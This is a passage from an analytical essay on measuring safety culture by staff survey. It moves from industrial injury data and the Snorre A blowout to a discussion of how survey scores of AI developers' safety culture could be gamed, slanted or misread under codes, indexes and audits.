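The link between scores and injuries across groups does not show what happens to injuries when a program raises one group's score. Christian and colleagues assume a process in which climate affects what workers know and how motivated they are, these affect how safely they work, and safe work prevents injuries. A supervisor who starts stopping dangerous jobs starts this process, but a foreman who tells his crew to tick "agree" raises the score without changing the climate or the crew's knowledge, motivation or behavior. Scores can therefore stop predicting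 injuries once managers make the score a target, as Goodhart's law implies.

Injuries can also lower climate ratings. Suppose two crews work equally safely, but in March a hoist fails and injures someone in one of them. In April, that crew gives lower ratings because its members have just watched a colleague get hurt. Anyone who compares the April ratings with the past year's injuries will find that the lower-scoring crew had more injuries, and may conclude that poor climate causes accidents.

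Counting only injuries that happen after the survey avoids this mistake but not others. A crew with worn-out equipment may give low ratings and have injuries year after year. Its ratings then predict future injuries well because the equipment causes both. A poster campaign that raised the ratings would not prevent those injuries. Replacing the equipment would reduce injuries and probably raise the ratings too.

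Some of the association in the meta-analysis could also come from workers who fear their managers and therefore both rate safety highly and underreport injuries.

Injury counts at a single site are usually too small to show whether a program worked. Suppose that sites' scores typically differ from the company average by 8 points and their yearly injuries by 6, and that the correlation between the two is −0.3. If all of that correlation were causal, a gain of 4 points would prevent about 0.9 injuries a year. A site that averages 20 injuries a year will often have 4 or 5 more or fewer by chance, which would hide an effect that small. A change from 20 injuries to 16 or 24 the year after a program is therefore weak evidence of whether it worked.

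#### Everyday injuries and major accidents

A score that tracks cuts and falls may not predict rare disasters well. BST itself distinguished the two, noting that problems with ordinary workplace safety are more straightforward and that fixing them is less likely to affect a mission's schedule and budget. In 2003, the year of the Columbia accident, NASA ranked first among federal agencies in a government survey of the best places to work. That survey was not about safety climate, but it shows that employees can think highly of their employer while engineers' warnings fail to reach senior managers.

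In 2017, *RNNP*, a survey by Norway's petroleum safety regulator, Havtil, showed that workers' answers about safety culture had become worse and serious injuries had increased, but the indicators for major accidents had improved. In follow-up interviews, more employees expressed concern that changes in recent years had unintentionally increased risk. The employees may have been wrong, or they may have noticed something that would only show up in the indicators later.

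It is hard to test whether surveys can predict a disaster, because disasters are rare and few happen soon after a survey. Staff on Snorre A, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, took a safety culture survey in 2003, and in 2004 the platform had a gas blowout that nearly became a major accident. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared the survey with two investigations of the blowout to judge how well such surveys predict accidents.

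The comparison has a great advantage over most research on culture and accidents because the staff gave their answers before anyone knew what would happen. The investigators, however, knew about the blowout, so they would have searched for failings, and they could probably find some on a platform that had no blowout. A year had also passed, and conditions may have changed. If the score was good, this platform shows that a good score does not rule out a serious accident, but one platform can't show whether those with good scores have fewer of them. That would take records from many platforms over many years.

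The blowout also shows how hard it is to write survey items about disasters. A 2008 World Oil article attributes the loss of control to a culture of optimising business performance. Staff first shut down production and cut the main power, as the procedures required. About 35 people stayed on board to regain control of the well. They broke several safety regulations by restoring the power, then pumped drilling mud into the well and stopped the gas. The article credits their imagination for the recovery. An honest member of that crew would have to disagree with the item "My co-workers always follow safety procedures", even though breaking the rules helped to save the platform. Rules still matter, since crews that break them on ordinary days are presumably more dangerous, but both kinds of crew would get the same low score on this item.

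Some researchers respond by adding interviews. Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, found differences between questionnaires and interviews in a 2010 assessment of Norway's rail administration, and argues that questionnaires alone are insufficient. A follow-up study in 2011 found that the administration had put significant effort into fixing the problems, but Rolfsen suggests that the fixes suffered from the same organisational shortcomings they were supposed to cure. If a survey had asked staff there whether management was working on safety, honest answers could have produced a good score even if the fixes were flawed.

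Interviews can also miss problems if the interviewer leaves promptly. At NASA, some people waited until their colleagues had left a group session before telling BST about barriers to communication, and others handed over written notes.

### How much a rise should change a manager's mind

Managers can treat a rise in scores as evidence of some strength, rather than accepting or rejecting the six-premise argument outright. To judge how strong it is, they can ask how much more likely the rise would be if the program had worked than if it hadn't.

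Suppose the company's managers think there is a 50% chance that the program improved true climate. If it did, they expect a gain of 4 points or more over the comparison site 80% of the time. If it didn't, they expect such a gain 60% of the time, because the training taught staff the expected answers. After seeing the gain, they should put the chance that the program worked at:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 57%

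The survey has barely changed their view. If an outside body had run it, with wording the trainers had never seen, a false gain might occur only 20% of the time, and the same calculation would give 80%. These figures are invented, but the second survey would be stronger evidence from any starting point. A gain of any size is weak evidence if the survey would probably have shown one even without a real improvement.

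Evidence from outside the survey can be more informative. The company could check the maintenance logs at both sites to see how quickly crews repair reported hazards. Suppose crews at the program site now repair them noticeably faster than crews at the comparison site, and managers put the chance of this at 70% if the program worked and 20% if it didn't. Even with the weaker survey, the chance that the program worked rises to about 82%, provided that the logs and the survey can't go wrong for the same reason.

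If the site manager's bonus depends on both the survey score and the hazard log, good results on both are little better evidence than a good result on one, because the manager could coach the crews and close log entries early. An assessor can guard against early closure by picking 30 closed entries at random and checking on site whether the hazards have been fixed.

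## Scoring the safety culture of AI developers by survey

Several groups want to judge AI developers partly by asking their staff about safety. Such a score would be harder to check than one from a factory, because a factory can compare its ratings with its injury record, and an AI developer may have no such record. Antonsen, similarly, could compare a survey with a blowout. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that other industries improved their safety by learning from accidents, while some harms from AI, such as biological weapons made with its help, could be irreversible.

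The evidence on what distorts survey answers comes from hospitals, factories, universities and the US Navy. Applying it to AI developers is an inference, although some documented facts about these companies suggest which effects would be strongest.

### Who has proposed staff surveys

The most official proposal is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces the final text on an unofficial website. Companies that sign up to the chapter commit to promoting "a healthy risk culture", and Measure 8.3 gives seven examples of indicators. One is that "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising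 concerns about systemic risks", know where to raise them and understand the company's safety framework. (A safety framework is a company's policy for keeping catastrophic risks at an acceptable level.)

Measure 8.3 joins its seven examples with "and/or", so a company can sign the Code and never survey anyone. The measure sets no minimum response rate or pass mark, and it has no rule about who runs the survey or sees the results. The Code is more demanding about tests of AI models. Its glossary mentions large enough samples and controls for confounding variables as ways to show that such tests are sound.

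The Code's wording also treats a favourable result as the sign of a healthy culture. If a survey finds that half a company's staff are afraid to raise concerns, and the company then replaces the manager they fear, the survey has been useful, but it doesn't count as a healthy sign until the fear has gone. Companies would have less reason to want flattering answers if the Code rewarded them for running the survey and fixing the problems it found.

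Seven outside experts graded nine AI companies using 37 indicators for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. One indicator covers reporting culture, and the best practice for it includes at least one anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear".

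The Institute sent a questionnaire to the companies rather than surveying their staff, and five of the nine answered. The whistleblowing questions cover written policies, reporting channels and contracts, but not whether the company has surveyed its employees. The evidence on reporting culture at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI includes dismissals, lawsuits, leaks and contract terms, but no staff surveys. The Institute acknowledges that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture.

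For SaferAI, another nonprofit, Stelling and colleagues rated 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. They gave xAI 50% on risk culture, citing its statement that it may survey employees. That survey would collect employees' views and forecasts of developments in AI, so it wouldn't show whether anyone is afraid to report a problem. A company can evidently raise its rating with a statement that isn't about culture and commits it to nothing. Stelling and colleagues say they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is.

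Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, suggest anonymous surveys for a narrower purpose than scoring safety culture. In the reviews they discuss, an outside firm checks whether a company follows its own framework. They worry that staff will hold back when the reviewers ask questions, and they offer anonymous surveys as one remedy.

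### How a score could acquire stakes

A staff survey would have little effect on a company's overall score in the Index today. That score is the average of the company's scores in six subject areas, and reporting culture is one of four indicators in one of those areas. If the reviewers weighted the four indicators equally, which they don't have to do, raising this one from an F (worth 0) to an A (worth 4) would add 4 ÷ 24 = 0.17 points to the overall score. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points, so a survey alone wouldn't change who comes first, but it could change the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are only 0.01 points apart.

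Small differences in scores can matter because they affect a developer's reputation. The Future of Life Institute says it wants the Index to create "reputational pressure", and the press reports the grades (for example, Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. They also expect investors to use assessments of safety frameworks to judge their own exposure to AI risks. Those assessments cover documents, but investors could use a staff survey score in the same way.

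The law could also penalize honest survey scores. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, although the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. A company that promised in its framework to keep 70% of staff comfortable about raising concerns might then be fined for an honest score of 65%. Its lawyers would probably advise it to promise only to run a survey, or to write that it "may" run one.

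The whistleblower protections in SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for concerns about catastrophic risk, and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Reports made through the channel could serve as a partial check on a survey, but if 95% of staff say they are comfortable raising concerns and nobody has used the channel in two years, there may have been nothing to report, or those staff may not have answered candidly.

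Outside auditors could also score safety culture. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that third parties check developers' safety practices and claims using deep access to non-public information, which could include survey results. Existing commitments are narrower. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, has promised annual audits of whether it complies with its framework. When Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic, it had promised reviews about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) reports little evidence that outside checks on AI developers extend to how the whole organisation is run. An auditor who scored culture would therefore be doing something new, whether a law, an industry agreement or the company itself had called for the audit.

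### What is different about AI developers

#### Small teams

Only a few people at an AI developer may ever have a serious safety concern to raise, because only a few see the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer has 1,000 staff, of whom 40 run these tests. If 80% of the other 960 say they could raise a concern without fear, but only 25% of the testers do, the company's score is 78%. Staff such as accountants and recruiters have answered honestly, but most have never had to raise a concern. The company passes the Index's 70% mark even though three-quarters of the people most likely to find a problem are afraid to report it.

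Reporting the testers' score separately solves this problem but makes individuals easier to identify when the group is small. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its safety centre has a little over ten technical staff. If nine out of ten people agree with an item, their manager can probably guess who didn't.

Withholding the scores of small teams doesn't always protect their anonymity. If a department of 50 people scores 80%, then 40 of them answered favourably. If the company also publishes scores for every team except one, and those teams have 36 favourable answers from 42 people, anyone can work out that four of the eight people in the missing team didn't answer favourably. Staff at an AI developer are probably better than most at noticing this, so they may answer more cautiously than people elsewhere who get the same promise of anonymity.

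#### Shares in the company

Homewood and colleagues worry that a rise in a company's market value acts as a shared reward for all its staff. They cite a study that found employees may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward.

Suppose an employee owns $1 million of her company's shares and is one of 500 people who answer a survey whose results will be published. Her answer can move the score by 0.2 points. If a fall of 10 points would cut the company's value by 1%, an unfavourable answer would cost her 0.02% of her holding, or $200. There is no evidence that investors would react to a culture score at all, and few people would do this calculation. But an employee could still feel that a bad headline would hurt her and her colleagues. This motive mostly disappears if nobody outside the company sees the score.

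#### Confidentiality terms

The Future of Life Institute records public disputes at OpenAI over clauses that restricted criticism of the company or let it claw back equity. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in 2024. At Meta, an emergency arbitration ruling barred a former director from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with each breach costing her $50,000.

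Confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses matter little when someone ticks a number from 1 to 5, but they could discourage written comments, which are usually the most useful part of a survey for fixing problems. OpenAI told the Institute that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures but make exceptions for disclosures within the company or to regulators, and that it uses non-disparagement clauses only in specific mutual agreements. An outside firm that runs a survey for an auditor is neither part of the company nor a regulator, so an employee could reasonably wonder whether a comment about an unreleased model would breach her contract. The company could remove this doubt by stating in writing, before the survey, that staff may tell the firm anything relevant to safety.

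#### Staff who know how tests fail

OpenAI listed teams that work on "dangerous capability evaluations" and "alignment evaluations" among its safety researchers. People who design tests will probably recognise a planted item, such as a question about a fire drill that never happened, and understand why the same question appears twice. This could make coaching and careless answers harder to detect. It could also improve the data, since people who have seen a measure become less useful may be less willing to give flattering answers. There seems to be no research on which effect is stronger.

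Before sending out the survey, a developer could ask its own evaluators to look for ways to identify a respondent or to raise the score without improving the safety culture.

#### Critics who speak in public

The Future of Life Institute describes resignations over safety at OpenAI that led to a "Right-to-Warn" movement in June 2024, which called for stronger whistleblower protection. Staff who criticise their employer in public are unlikely to flatter it in an anonymous survey. Some may also have a reason to score it low, for example if they think a bad published score would force the company to slow down. Employees' loyalty and shareholdings would then push the score up while campaigning pushed it down. British universities faced similar opposing pressures when some lecturers asked for high ratings and the student union called for students to sabotage them.

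Resignations can also raise a score, as they could at the example site, and a few are enough in a small team. If three of the five critics on a safety team of 20 leave and the company doesn't replace them, the team's score rises from 75% to 88%. Surveying people who recently left would catch this, although they may have signed agreements that make them cautious. When the Institute asked whom OpenAI's policy protects from retaliation, OpenAI's answer did not include former employees.

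The Institute treats having few public leaks as good practice, on the theory that the company is dealing with problems internally. A lack of leaks is hard to interpret, though. The Institute found no public record of whistleblowing, retaliation or leaks at DeepSeek or Z.ai, but its reviewers gave both companies an F for governance and accountability. Public criticism may mean that a company has serious problems, or that its staff feel able to talk about them.

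#### Safety frameworks that change

A survey might ask staff whether their company follows its safety framework, but the answers depend on what the framework promises. If a company has promised to pause development when its safeguards fall short, and it carries on anyway, staff who know this will disagree that it follows the framework. If the company then deletes the promise, they can truthfully agree the following year, although its conduct is the same.

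Some companies have loosened their frameworks. The Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic publicly explained its change at length, and that xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. A higher compliance score after such a revision is very weak evidence of improved safety. Survey designers can avoid this problem by asking about conduct, such as whether the company has released a model while staff were still worried about its test results.

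A developer's score can also fall while its safety practices stay the same. The Institute describes a sharp increase in the ability of AI models to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. An engineer who rated the company's precautions a 4 in January might give the same precautions a 3 in June, because she now thinks they have more to guard against. This looks like a response shift, but the lower rating may be correct, because the same precautions may no longer be good enough.

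### Three ways to run a survey

The main choices are who runs the survey and who sees the score.

| | The company runs it and chooses what to release | An auditor runs it and publishes the score | An outside body runs it for diagnosis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects it invites most | Fear of identification, coaching, selective administration | Loyalty, concern for share value, coaching, campaigns for low scores | Careless answers if nothing changes afterwards |
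| What it can still show | Problems the company admits to | Serious problems, if the score is low despite the pressure | Which teams are afraid to speak, and about what |
| Who can rely on it | Mostly the company | Outsiders, with caution | The company and its board |

#### A company-run survey

A company that runs its own survey can do it cheaply and often, but it also controls the staff list, the date, the questions and the release of results. The Index's best practice calls for at least one survey that reaches 70%, so a company could run several and show only the best. If the true figure is 65% and 200 randomly chosen staff answer each time, a single survey has about an 8% chance of reaching 70%. With four surveys a year, the chance that at least one reaches it is about 28%. The Institute could prevent this by asking for the results of every survey in the past two years.

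Company-run surveys are most believable when the results are bad, because a company has little reason to invent bad news about itself. Favourable results need support from evidence the company doesn't control.

#### A published score from an auditor

An auditor who holds the staff list and sets the date prevents most selective administration of the survey, and managers can't see individual forms. But publishing the score gives the whole company a reason to care about it, and some measures meant to get staff to speak up can become coaching. Homewood and colleagues suggest that managers set "explicit expectations" about what staff should share with reviewers. This helps if managers tell staff they can share everything, but giving examples of suitable answers would look like coaching. Homewood and colleagues also mention bonuses for complying with the framework. A bonus that depended on the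 survey results would bring back the problem of managers being paid per point.

Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors want to keep large clients, and that this pressure is greater for small auditing firms, for which one AI developer could be a large share of revenue. Auditors also make money from a good reputation, which gives them a reason to resist that pressure. Homewood and colleagues compare possible reviewers, including accountants, law firms and specialists in testing AI models, on five kinds of expertise or standing. Experience of running staff surveys is not among them, so an auditor would probably have to bring in a survey specialist.

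Failing a published survey would be stronger evidence about a developer's safety climate than passing it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of developers with a good climate would reach a pass mark of 70%, and that 70% of those with a poor climate would also reach it because of employees' loyalty, their shares in the company and coaching. Someone who initially put the chance of a good climate at 50% should raise it to only 58% after a pass but cut it to 14% after a failure. The asymmetry holds whenever pressure pushes most scores up. If critics organised to push scores down, a failure would be weaker evidence of a poor climate.

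A published score would also be a weak basis for ranking companies. In the Taiwanese hospital, nurses reacted much more to observers than physicians did, which reversed the ranking of the two groups. Staff at different AI developers may likewise feel different amounts of pressure, depending on how many shares they own and what their contracts allow. Changes in one company's score over time are somewhat easier to interpret, as long as the questions, staff list and stakes stay the same.

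#### A confidential survey for diagnosis

When a survey is used only to find problems, nobody gains much from a high score. In the invented example, perhaps 90% of companies with a good climate would reach the 70% mark in a confidential survey, compared with 30% of those with a poor one. After a pass, the same reader should put the chance of a good climate at 75%. But a reader who works for a regulator or an investor never sees the result.

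A confidential survey can also be easy to ignore, as the Navy's private reports to commanders probably were. The company could instead send the results to people who can act on them and whom the survey doesn't rate. OpenAI's board has a safety and security committee that can review management's decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse those decisions. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the board and receives reports on the company's safeguards. Either body could receive the testers' score, without names or identifying comments, and ask management how it plans to respond.

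The public could still learn something without a published score. The disclosure options that Homewood and colleagues list include acknowledging only that a review took place. For a staff survey, an auditor could also confirm that everyone was invited, publish the response rate for each large group, and report how many of the resulting repairs the company had finished. A company could still choose easy repairs, but the auditor could inspect them. Measure 8.3 gives examples rather than a fixed test, so a company could probably present this information as evidence of a healthy risk culture.

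Confidentiality is hard to guarantee at companies whose internal documents have leaked before, such as xAI. Lawsuits are another risk, since Homewood and colleagues note that a review could help to establish negligence if it showed that a company knew of possible harms and did nothing. If a law firm ran the survey, attorney-client privilege might protect the results in many jurisdictions, but the company's lawyers would then control the evidence. Staff who expected the score to become public would have the same reasons to slant their answers as in a published survey, and one leak could be enough to make them expect it.
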